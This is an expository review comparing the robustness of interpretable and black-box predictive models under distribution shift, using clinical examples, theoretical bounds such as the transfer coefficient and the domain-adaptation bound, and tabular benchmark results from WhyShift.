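# Robustness of interpretable and black-box models under distribution shift

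## What is being compared, and what counts as robust

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown about a case from recorded data. For example, it might use blood test results to estimate a patient's chance of dying in hospital. People fit the rule to past cases and then use it on new ones, which are rarely quite like the old. The new cases may come from another hospital, a later year or another country, and the model's accuracy usually falls as a result. Statisticians call the difference between the old and new data a distribution shift. The setting that supplied the training data is the source, and the setting where people use the model is the target.

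Researchers disagree about whether the type of model affects robustness to distribution shift. Some expect interpretable models, which a person can read, to be more robust than black-box models, which are too complicated for anyone to follow, or at least to be easier to fix after a shift. Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of "interpretable" and "robust".

### Readable, opaque and sparse models

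An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can read and follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found the model by searching records from Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules.

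A black-box model is too large or tangled to follow directly. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, trained one on patients from seven Toronto hospitals. It is a recurrent neural network that takes in 91 features of a hospital stay, day by day, and estimates the chance of death within two weeks. With two layers of 128 cells it has roughly a quarter of a million weights, and nobody reads those. (Rudin also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret. Secrecy is a separate problem, and the term here covers only complexity.)

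A sparse model has only a few features, rules or nonzero weights. Rudin's example is a scoring system that predicts arrest within three years of release. It has five items, each of which adds or subtracts one point. Prior arrests, arrests under local ordinances and release between the ages of 18 and 24 add points, while release at 40 or later subtracts one. A score of 0 corresponds to a risk of 26.9%, and a score of 2 to a risk of 73.1%.

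Readability and simplicity usually go together, but a model can have one without the other. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews conflicting results on whether people find shorter rules more interpretable, so shortness doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the two properties separately by showing 3,800 participants models that behaved identically but had more or fewer inputs, with the workings either visible or hidden. Participants were better at working out what a model would predict when it had few inputs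 and they could see its workings.

The distinction matters because the two properties could help in different ways. Limiting a model's size changes how it behaves in a new hospital even if nobody inspects it, while readability has an effect only if someone reads the model, notices something wrong and changes it.

### One model, two hospitals

Suppose a university hospital builds a model to estimate each patient's risk of dying within two weeks, and a nearby community hospital adopts it. At least three things can differ between the hospitals.

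The patients may differ. For example, the community hospital might admit more elderly people from nursing homes, while a patient with given test results runs the same risk at either hospital. This is covariate shift, in which the frequency or range of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome does not. The model can still perform worse, because most of its patients are now of a kind that was rare in its training data. These differences between hospitals are large. In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, researchers trained classifiers to predict from clinical data which of two hospitals a patient came from. The classifiers averaged 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared three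 intensive-care databases and found that, for each pair, 18 to 29 of 48 clinical measurements differed clearly on all four summary statistics tested.

Deaths may also be rarer or more common in the new hospital. Such a change in the frequency of the outcome is called label shift. If one patient in ten dies at the university hospital and one in twenty at the community hospital, a model fitted to the first will tend to overestimate risk at the second, even if it still ranks patients correctly.

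The relation between inputs and outcome can also change. This is called concept shift, and technical papers often write it as a Y|X shift. If the community hospital treats falling blood pressure earlier and more aggressively, fewer deaths follow a low reading there. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a real case from a US hospital, where COVID-19 broke the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital withdrew the algorithm.

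*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) notes that real shifts nearly always mix the three in unknown proportions. Benchmark experiments can measure how much of the mixture is concept shift in ordinary tabular data. The boundaries are also less firm than the definitions suggest. If frailty affects both a patient's test results and the risk of death, and neither hospital records it, a frailer population changes the inputs and, quite possibly, how those inputs relate to the risk of death. For this reason, *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops the usual assumption that this relation stays fixed under covariate shift.

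Robustness can also depend on the direction of the shift. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones.

### Four measures of a move

The plainest measure is accuracy on the target, the share of cases the model gets right in the new setting. A second is the shift gap, which Gardner and colleagues define as

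shift gap = accuracy on the target − accuracy on the source,

with both figures taken on cases the model did not see in training. The condition is important. A model that has half memorized its training cases does better on them than on any fresh case, and a comparison with training accuracy would blame the move for what is really overfitting. In their benchmark, a well-tuned ensemble of boosted trees has a gap of −6.30 percentage points when it predicts deaths in intensive care for patients with a different type of insurance.

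A model with a larger gap can still be the more accurate one after a shift. Many arguments go wrong because they equate robustness with a small gap. If a flexible model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% at the community hospital and a simple model's falls from 82% to 78%, their gaps are −10 and −4 points. The hospital should still prefer the flexible model, because it is right more often there, although its lead has shrunk from eight points to two. The simple model would be the better choice only if the flexible one lost more than twelve points.

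A small drop in accuracy doesn't by itself make a model good, because even a predictor that ignores its inputs can achieve one. If 70% of patients in both hospitals recover without complications, a rule that predicts "no complications" for everyone is 70% accurate in both, so its gap is zero even though it is useless. (If the share of patients without complications fell to 60%, the rule's accuracy would fall with it.) Gardner and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real methods. Some training procedures designed for robustness shrank the gap but also lowered accuracy on the source.

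When there is more than one target, worst-case accuracy is a separate measure. The figures below are invented and extend the same example to two more hospitals.

| Model | Source | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Average over A–C | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 90% | 80% | 86% | 71% | 79% | 71% |
| Simple | 82% | 78% | 79% | 76% | 77.7% | 76% |
| Same answer for everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

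If the three hospitals have equal numbers of patients, someone who runs all of them and wants the most correct predictions overall would pick the flexible model. A regulator who has to license one model for hospitals beyond these three might just as reasonably pick the simple one.

Part of a gap may also arise because the target is harder for any model. Tranchellini and colleagues score sepsis models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. One type of neural network scored 0.748 when they trained and tested it on a Swiss database, and 0.610 when they tested the Swiss-trained network on a large American one. The same type of network, trained on the American data from the start, scored only 0.702 there. About a third of the 0.138 fall therefore reflects a harder target, and local training could have recovered the rest.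 Because targets differ in difficulty, we can't compare two models tested on different targets by their gaps alone.

The last measure, calibration, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a test of two heart-risk scores on two million British patients. The scores ranked patients almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for the first and 0.776 for the second. But at the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, the first picked out 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the second picked out 206 because it overestimated risk.

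Interpretable models can also fail under distribution shift. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a logistic regression, a weighted sum of patient characteristics, for diagnosing blocked coronary arteries. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients at 18 centers, 31% of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% of patients had it. This higher frequency alone should have made the model's estimates too low, but they were too high and too extreme, so something other than the frequency must have been wrong. Re-estimating the weights on local patients improved the estimates.

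"Robust" also commonly means resistant to an adversary who alters inputs to fool the model. Evidence about this kind of robustness is mixed, and it doesn't carry over to natural differences between hospitals. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) reports that an interpretable model of emotion in music withstood such attacks better than ordinary black-box models. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that short rule lists can fail badly when an attacker flips only a few features in each record.

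### The case for readable models, and the objection

The claim that interpretable models are more robust combines three claims. The first is that they degrade less, which can mean a smaller shift gap (the weak form) or higher accuracy on the target (the strong form). The second is that they degrade more predictably, so that someone who knows the losses at a few hospitals can make a fair guess about the next. The third is that people can repair them because their shortcuts are visible. A shortcut, or spurious proxy, is a feature that predicts the outcome in the source but stops doing so, or reverses, in the target.

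The size of the accuracy loss, its predictability, and whether it can be repaired need different evidence. Comparing two carefully tuned models on one target can show something about the size of the loss, but testing predictability requires many targets. Evidence of repair must show that a person spotted the shortcut and removed it, and that accuracy on the target then rose. Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

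In the best-known argument for interpretable models, Rudin claims that complex classifiers and much simpler ones often don't differ significantly in accuracy on structured data with meaningful features. On the Broward County data, the three-rule list above has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score US courts use, which has more than 130 inputs. In Rudin's own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But being able to interpret the results let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing those improved accuracy significantly. Rudin also argues that a separate explanation of a black box is no substitute for an interpretable model, since an explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%.

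Longer lists of inputs also make errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Rudin says less about distribution shift itself. She warns that proprietary medical models can be fragile, and that even new x-ray equipment can substantially reduce their accuracy. Her main example is a neural network for chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, a sign of which machine took the picture. Rudin writes that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, but the paper doesn't test this prediction about what people would see, and the researchers who built the x-ray network did notice the problem. The accuracy comparisons with COMPAS come from a single county, so they are evidence about whether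 readability reduces accuracy, but provide little evidence about how a model performs when it is moved elsewhere.

The main counterclaim is that readable models can also rely on spurious proxies. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, are sympathetic to simple models but concede that a linear model will learn a misleading cue if the cue has a straight-line association with the outcome. In the hospital case, doctors at the university hospital might order a certain blood test only when a patient worries them. "Test ordered" then predicts death, and a scoring system may well give it a point. If the community hospital runs the test on everyone, every patient there gets the point. Changes in testing habits do similar damage in practice. When the frequency of two blood tests changed at one Toronto hospital, the network that Subasri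 and colleagues had trained became worse at ranking patients within several groups, and its AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease.

Because the point for "test ordered" is printed on the card, a doctor may object to it, but seeing a feature is different from knowing that it will fail. Lipton notes that a linear model may give flu vaccination a positive or a negative weight for flu risk, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Either sign can seem sensible or mistaken. The much-cited pneumonia data, in which asthma was associated with a lower risk of death, raise the same difficulty.

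### Near-ties and the Rashomon set

All this would matter less if the training data picked out one best model. Usually they don't. The statistician Leo Breiman named the problem in 2001 after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give contradictory but equally plausible accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose performance on the training data is within a small tolerance of the best. In the notation of Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, for a class F, a loss L (the average error on the training data) and a best model f\*, it is

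R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }.

The tolerance ε typically corresponds to one to three percentage points of accuracy. The set can be very large. On a dataset of COMPAS cases, Parikh reports that more than 1,000 small decision trees come within 1% of the best one, though they have substantially different structures and use the variables differently. Models of different types can also perform almost equally well. On a credit-scoring dataset, a logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a neural network 0.792. On the same dataset, boosted trees relied most on an external risk rating, while the logistic regression relied on how much of their available credit people had used.

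Models with nearly equal accuracy on the source can perform very differently on the target if they rely on different features and one of those features changes its meaning. Source accuracy doesn't show which model will do worse, so robustness can be a reason to choose one over another. In the 90/82 example, the simple model started eight points behind, so it would be more accurate on the target only if its accuracy fell by over eight points less than the other model's. When two models are tied on the source, the one with the smaller gap is also more accurate on the target. This choice will come up more often as AI systems design more of the models in use, because Hsu and colleagues list automated model search as one source of many near-optimal models, and people may not have examined any of them closely.

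Rudin also uses the set to argue that choosing a readable model need not reduce accuracy much. If many different models are about equally good, the set probably includes one that a person can read. The argument depends on noise in the data, which makes many models hard to tell apart. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) restates the argument and adds that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems without noise.

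Membership in the set also guarantees little about how well a model will perform at a new hospital. Hsu and colleagues prove that under a small covariate shift, models within ε/2 of the best on the source stay within ε of the best on the target, but all of them may perform worse there than on the source. The theorem requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how different two distributions are) between the two populations to be at most ε²/8, which is 0.00005 for a tolerance of two percentage points. With two populations that close, even the best possible classifier could correctly guess which one a patient came from at most 50.25% of the time. Actual hospitals differ far more than that, as the score of 0.94 shows.

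## Mathematical results on when a restricted model loses less

Other theorems allow much larger differences between source and target. They show that a model too simple to learn all of the old relation between inputs and outcome can be more accurate on the target than a more flexible model when that relation changes, but much less accurate when only the inputs change.

The theorems compare flexible models with restricted ones, which can take only certain shapes, such as straight lines. They do not depend on whether a person can interpret the model.

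### When part of the relation does not carry over

Lin and colleagues prove a simple result in favor of restriction, their Proposition 1. It applies to numerical outcomes such as days spent in hospital, and it measures error by the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Suppose that blood pressure is the only input. At the source hospital, patients with reading x stay for an average of

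ℓ(x) + gₛ(x)

days, where ℓ is a straight line and gₛ is whatever the line leaves out. For example, gₛ might be U-shaped because patients with very low or very high pressure stay longer than the line implies. The target hospital has the same line but a different leftover curve, gₜ.

A flexible model that has learned the source relation perfectly predicts ℓ + gₛ, and a linear model predicts ℓ alone. At the target, the linear model therefore misses gₜ, and the flexible model is off by gₜ − gₛ. Write ‖g‖² for the average of g(x)² over patients, and ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ for the average of the product gₛ(x)gₜ(x). Then

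linear error = ‖gₜ‖² + noise

flexible error = ‖gₜ − gₛ‖² + noise = ‖gₜ‖² − 2⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ + ‖gₛ‖² + noise.

The noise is variation that neither model could predict, and it cancels in the subtraction:

flexible error − linear error = ‖gₛ‖² − 2⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ = ‖gₛ‖² × (1 − 2A), where A = ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ / ‖gₛ‖².

The transfer coefficient A measures how much of the source curve remains at the target. The linear model has the smaller error whenever A is below 1/2.

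The reason for the one half is easiest to see when the target curve is a shrunken copy of the source curve. The linear model includes none of the source curve and the flexible model includes all of it, so the model with the lower loss is the one that includes closer to the amount present in the target. The table sets ‖gₛ‖² to 1 and leaves out the noise.

| Setting | Linear error | Flexible error | Flexible minus linear |
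|---|---|---|---|
| Source (A = 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Target, A = 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −0.60 |
| Target, A = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Target, A = 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | +0.40 |
| Target, A = −0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | +2.00 |

In the last row, the curve bends the other way, so patients with extreme readings now go home sooner than the line predicts, but the flexible model still predicts longer stays for them than the line does.

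The linear model does better than the flexible model on change in error for every A below 1, but it is more accurate only for A below 1/2. At A = 0.8, for instance, the linear model's error is 0.36 lower than at the source, because the curvature it cannot fit is smaller, while the flexible model's error is 0.04 higher.

The proposition rests on four assumptions:

- The input has the same distribution at both hospitals.
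- Both hospitals share the straight-line part, and the linear models on offer are the same.
- The leftover curves contain no straight-line trend, because ℓ has already absorbed it.
- The noise averages zero at every value of the input.

Even if the line also changes, the comparison between the two models depends on A, because both keep the same outdated line and lose the same amount from it. The linear model's own error, however, can rise without limit.

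Lin and colleagues caution that the threshold of 1/2 is specific to this setup. Classification, calibration, rare but severe failures, and problems where overprediction is worse than underprediction all need their own analysis. If the outcome follows the same sine curve in every hospital, a model that omits the curve underfits. They also point out that a well-regularized flexible model (one whose training penalizes complexity) may learn something close to a line on its own, and that additive models and shallow trees can keep part of the curvature.

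### Limited data and missing variables

No hospital has enough records to learn gₛ perfectly. Let V_F and V_L be the average squared errors that the flexible and linear models pick up from fitting limited data. Lin and colleagues show that the linear model then wins in expectation whenever

A < 1/2 + (V_F − V_L) / (2‖gₛ‖²).

With ‖gₛ‖² = 1 and an excess estimation error of 0.2, the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.6. At A = 0.55, a perfectly trained flexible model would have been better than the restricted model by 0.1, but the hospital's actual flexible model is worse by 0.1. The formula also assumes that the flexible model's estimation errors do not align, on average, with the change between the hospitals, which the paper calls a strong assumption. A flexible model does not necessarily have a larger estimation error, since regularization can keep it small.

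In this example, the flexible model's lead on the source is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In general, the threshold equals 1 minus half the source lead. When the two models tie on the source, the threshold is therefore 1, and any weakening of the curve makes the linear model better. This is a reason to choose the simpler of two tied models, provided that the shift is of the kind the proposition describes.

One possible reason a curve would fade more than a line is that hospital records omit some variables. Suppose that frailty lengthens stays equally everywhere but nobody records it. The model has to infer frailty from blood pressure. At the source, both very low and very high pressure are associated with frailty, so length of stay is U-shaped in blood pressure. If many low-pressure patients at the target are fit young athletes, low pressure is no longer a sign of frailty there, and the low-pressure arm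 of the U flattens. According to Lin and colleagues, missing variables cause trouble only when their link to the recorded ones differs between places. They add that the line may change too. It would in this example, because flattening one arm of a U tilts the best-fitting line.

Measurement error is another possible reason. If true and recorded pressure follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and each hospital standardizes its readings, then recording error multiplies the straight-line part of the relation by r, the quadratic part by r² and the cubic part by r³. Say r is 0.9 at the source and 0.6 at the target. The straight-line part shrinks to 67% of its source size and the quadratic part to 44%, which is below one half. So a worse measuring device can be enough to make the curve harmful while the slope, though too steep, is still useful. (It can't turn a curve into a line.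 A purely quadratic relation just becomes a weaker quadratic one.)

The value of A is hard to know in advance. A random split of the source records tests both models at A = 1, where the flexible model does best. Lin and colleagues recommend holding out whole hospitals or periods instead.

### When only the inputs move

Covariate shift is the reverse of the setup in Proposition 1. The classic result, from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), depends on whether the model is well-specified, meaning that the true relation is one of the shapes the model can take. If it is, ordinary fitting on the source, with no correction for the change in inputs, is optimal in large samples. Otherwise, it is best in large samples to weight each source case by how much more common its inputs are in the target than in the source.

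Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, explain geometrically how misspecified and well-specified models differ under covariate shift. A misspecified model converges to the closest available approximation of the truth, which depends on where the inputs lie, while a well-specified model converges to the truth itself, which is the same wherever the inputs lie.

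A simple example shows how much a linear model's error can grow when the inputs shift. Let the outcome be exactly y = x², with source inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and target inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. The least-squares line on the source is x − 1/6, and its mean squared error there is 1/180, or about 0.006. On the target, the line is off by x² − x + 1/6, and its mean squared error is about 1.34, which is 241 times as large. At x = 2, the line predicts about 1.83, but the true value is 4.

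The straight line 3x − 13/6 would have done well on the target, with an error of 0.006 between 1 and 2, but nothing in the source data favors it.

A finely split decision tree does even worse, with an error of 2.53, compared with 0 for the correct curve. Trees predict a constant within each final branch, so this one keeps predicting about 1 beyond the edge of the training data. The last column of the table shows the results when the source covers the whole range from 0 to 2.

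| Model | Source 0–1, tested on 0–1 | Source 0–1, tested on 1–2 | Source 0–2, tested on 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best line | 0.006 | 1.34 | 0.089 |
| Very fine tree | about 0 | 2.53 | about 0 |
| Correct curve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flexible tree is more accurate than the line where there is training data and less accurate where there is none. A readable one-term formula does best in every column. In this example, accuracy depends on the model having the right shape or, failing that, on having training data in the region where it is tested.

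The line's failure also occurs outside toy problems. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) warns medical researchers that an over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions of the input space. In simulations for *TILT* (2026), a linear model fitted to the source extrapolates poorly into the target region, though the researchers chose the data-generating curve to produce that result. Such demonstrations prove that the failure can happen but don't establish how often it does.

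### What weighting and flexibility can repair

If the source runs from 0 to 2 and the target from 1 to 2, cases above 1 get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0. The fitted line becomes 3x − 13/6 and its target error falls from 0.089 to 0.006, but half of the data goes unused. In realistic cases, a few source records may get very large weights, and the fit then depends on them. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, address this by raising the weights to various powers between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction) and averaging the resulting models. They confirm that all the powers lead to the same coefficients when the model is well-specified, so weighting then only adds variance.

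If the source stops at 1, there are no source data beyond 1 to weight. The ratio of target to source frequencies there is infinite, and *Lecture 3* (Feng and Tian, 2024), a set of course notes on covariate shift, lists this as a problem with no general fix. Someone has to supply the right shape from outside the data.

The alternative to weighting is a model flexible enough to contain the truth. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that for a broad range of well-specified models, ordinary fitting on source data alone is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. With n source cases, the target error beyond the unavoidable noise shrinks in proportion to

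Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n.

Here I_S describes how precisely the source cases determine the model's weights, and I_T describes how much those weights affect predictions on the target. The trace, Tr, adds up the mismatch over all the weights. It is large when target predictions depend on weights that the source cases barely determine.

Ge and colleagues suggest that modern models are often flexible enough to be approximately well-specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues similarly argue that very large models have often seemed robust to covariate shift because extra capacity brings them closer to being able to represent the true relation. They also show that covariate shift is still a problem for flexible models whenever they cannot represent the true relation, for example when a model can produce only smooth curves and the true relation has a jump.

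Even a model class that contains the truth can predict poorly on the target when the outcomes include noise, as the y = x² example shows. If source and target matched, the trace would equal the number of weights, which is 2 for a line, 3 for a quadratic and 4 for a cubic. With the source on 0 to 1 and the target on 1 to 2, the trace is 14 for the line, 255 for the quadratic and 5,884 for the cubic. If the noise has variance 1 and the source has 1,000 cases, the approximate errors beyond the noise, including the line's error from having the wrong shape, are as follows.

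| Model | Error on source | Error on target |
|---|---|---|
| Line (too simple) | 0.008 | 1.35 |
| Quadratic (correct) | 0.003 | 0.26 |
| Cubic (one term too many) | 0.004 | 5.88 |

The cubic is well-specified, since it equals the true curve when its last weight is zero. It is twice as accurate as the line on the source but more than four times worse on the target. The source data leave a small error in that last weight, and the effect of this error grows quickly outside the training range. The cubic would need about 4,400 source cases, rather than 1,000, to match the misspecified line on the target. The case for flexible models under covariate shift therefore depends at least as much on how well the source data cover the target range as on flexibility.

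### The domain-adaptation bound

Real moves usually change both the inputs and the relation. A theorem that covers the mixture appears in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns yes-or-no predictions, and it sets an upper limit on the target error of every rule h in a chosen class of rules:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

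The divergence d measures how much the two populations differ in terms of how often rules in this class disagree. Any two rules disagree on some share of patients at the source and some share at the target. The largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs of rules in the class, is ½d. The other term, λ, is the lowest joint error (source error plus target error) that any single rule in the class can reach.

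The proof takes three steps. Let h\* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong about a target patient, then either h\* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rules' disagreement rate at the target.
2. By the definition of d, that disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than the one at the source.
3. If the rules disagree about a source patient, one of them must be wrong. The disagreement rate at the source is therefore at most the source error of h plus the source error of h\*.

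Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h\* sum to λ.

Shrinking the class removes pairs of rules, so d cannot rise. It also removes candidates for h\*, so λ cannot fall. Suppose nurses at the source hospital round blood pressure down to the nearest ten, so 127 becomes 120, while a monitor at the target hospital records exact values. At both hospitals, true readings are spread evenly from 100 to 199, and patients deteriorate if their true reading is below 120 or at least 180. The table compares three classes of rules.

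| Rules allowed | Lowest source error | ½d | λ | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff: "below b" | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Two cutoffs: "below b, or c and above" | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Any rule at all | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

Two one-cutoff rules disagree on an unbroken band of readings. One of the bands whose share of records differs most between source and target contains only the reading 110. It holds 10% of the source records and 1% of the target's, so ½d is 0.09. Two unrestricted rules can disagree on exactly the readings that end in zero, which make up all of the source records and a tenth of the target's, so ½d is 0.90. But a one-cutoff rule can't flag both ends of the range, so the best one misses the 20% of patients at each hospital who have high readings.

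The 0.90 in the theorem reflects an error that can actually occur. An unrestricted rule can be right about every reading that ends in zero and wrong about all the others, which makes it perfect on the source and wrong about 90% of target patients. Among two-cutoff rules that fit the source perfectly, the worst is wrong about 18% of target patients. The two-cutoff class performs best because it is large enough to contain the true rule but too small to contain rules that treat readings ending in zero very differently from the others.

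For the one-cutoff class, the bound of 0.69 is far too high, since the rules that fit the source best have target errors between 0.20 and 0.29. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) argues more generally that the bound is often loose because λ counts errors from both populations, and that λ cannot be computed for most practical classes. A smaller bound is therefore weak evidence that a class will do better.

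Estimating d from samples loosens the bound further. Ben-David and colleagues add a term that depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For linear rules, this is the number of inputs plus one. With 10,000 patients from each hospital and 95% confidence, the extra term is 0.44 for a linear rule with five inputs and 1.71 for one with 91, the number the Toronto network uses. No error rate can exceed 1, so the second bound is uninformative, though large models may still transfer well.

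Restriction also can't help if a group of patients has opposite outcomes at the two hospitals. Suppose this group makes up 20% of patients at each hospital. Every rule is then wrong about the group at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 0.20 for both simple and complex classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states the general condition that a model can work in a new environment only if that environment is related in some way to the ones its developers observed.

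### What the answer depends on

Across these results, a restricted model does better than a flexible one when the part it leaves out changes, and when the flexible model would rely on patterns that the source data can't determine. It does worse when the part it leaves out is stable and important for the target inputs. Whether the same linear model does better or worse can therefore depend on the hospital it is moved to.

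Before adopting a model, a hospital can compare its own range of blood pressures with the source hospital's, and it can estimate d by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart. Neither check requires outcomes. A and λ are harder to estimate because both require outcomes from the target hospital or from similar hospitals. Without those outcomes, choosing between the simple model and the flexible one means guessing which parts of the relation between predictors and outcomes will hold at the target.

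## Benchmark experiments on tabular data

Researchers who have outcomes from both the source and the target can measure how often the relation between features and outcomes changes in real data, and which models do best when it does. Most of these tests use tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a feature.

WhyShift is the most informative benchmark for interpretable models because it has full results for logistic regression alongside black-box models. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the benchmark, which is built from five datasets. Three come from a US census survey and are used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict whether a road accident causes a long delay and whether a taxi ride lasts over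 half an hour. In most of the 22 settings, the researchers trained models on data from one state or city and tested them on up to 50 others. In two settings they tested on later years, and in another two they created an artificial shift from younger to older people.

The experiments covered 22 algorithms, including logistic regression, support vector machines, neural networks and tree ensembles, in more than 86,000 configurations. For each algorithm, the researchers kept the configuration that did best on fresh source data, as a developer without target outcomes would have to do.

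### Most large drops come mainly from concept shift

To find out how much of a drop in accuracy comes from concept shift, Liu and colleagues construct a shared population of people who could plausibly come from either place. If people with inputs x have frequency p(x) in the source and q(x) in the target, their weight in the shared population is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is small whenever either frequency is small. The calculation then goes from source to target in three steps:

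1. Move from the source population to the shared one, keeping the source's relation between inputs and outcome.
2. Stay with the shared population, but switch to the target's relation.
3. Move from the shared population to the target's.

The change in error at step 2 is due to concept shift, and the changes at steps 1 and 3 are due to covariate shift.

The researchers chose seven settings with contrasting kinds of shift and a total of 169 natural source-target pairs. They measured the performance drops with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees (many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones). Concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs where XGBoost lost more than eight percentage points. Covariate shift accounted for more of the drop than concept shift in most of the accident data and in the settings that test on later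 years.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause much of the concept shift, and adding English proficiency to the income data did remove most of the performance drop between California and Puerto Rico. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) expands the study to 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Concept shift is still the most common kind of shift in the expanded study. Training methods designed for robustness do no better there than ordinary ones, and the type of underlying model matters more than the details of the robust method.

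Some popular test datasets contain much less concept shift. For COMPAS and several other datasets, Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. It did nearly as well as the best model trained on the smallest group. A model that passes this kind of test, whether interpretable or black-box, has therefore not been tested against much change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

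### Logistic regression against boosted trees

The table shows accuracy on the source and on one chosen target in each of the seven settings.

| Setting | Share of drop from concept shift | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 89% | 80.5 → 73.2 | 81.4 → 71.7 |
| Moving house, Mississippi → Hawaii | 82% | 76.9 → 76.9 | 80.0 → 71.2 |
| Taxi rides, New York City → Bogotá | 100% | 83.6 → 73.7 | 86.5 → 73.0 |
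| Insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 62% | 83.2 → 66.3 | 85.8 → 70.1 |
| Accidents, California → Oregon | 60% | 82.3 → 67.7 | 86.6 → 65.4 |
| Insurance, New York, 2010 → 2017 | 13% | 75.3 → 66.7 | 79.0 → 71.6 |
| Income, younger → older (artificial) | 0% | 92.4 → 81.5 | 92.6 → 81.6 |

Logistic regression performs worse on the source in every row but better on the target in four of them, and its drop is smaller in five. Liu and colleagues report that tree ensembles, as a group, are competitive on the target in six of the seven settings, but that their drops are no smaller than those of other methods. They suggest that tree ensembles do well on the target simply because they fit the source better. The ranking of the algorithms also changes considerably from one shift to another.

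There are two reasons to doubt the strong form of the claim, that interpretable models are more accurate after a shift, even though the table alone looks like good evidence for it.

The most striking result, the zero drop between Mississippi and Hawaii, comes from a model that had learned very little. Logistic regression averaged 72.7% accuracy on the other states whichever of four states it was trained on, as we'd expect if it predicted "did not move" for almost everyone. Its macro-F1 score on those states was between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with about 0.59 to 0.61 for XGBoost. Macro-F1 gives both outcomes equal weight, so a model that rarely predicts the less common one scores badly. Always predicting "did not move" would score about 0.42.

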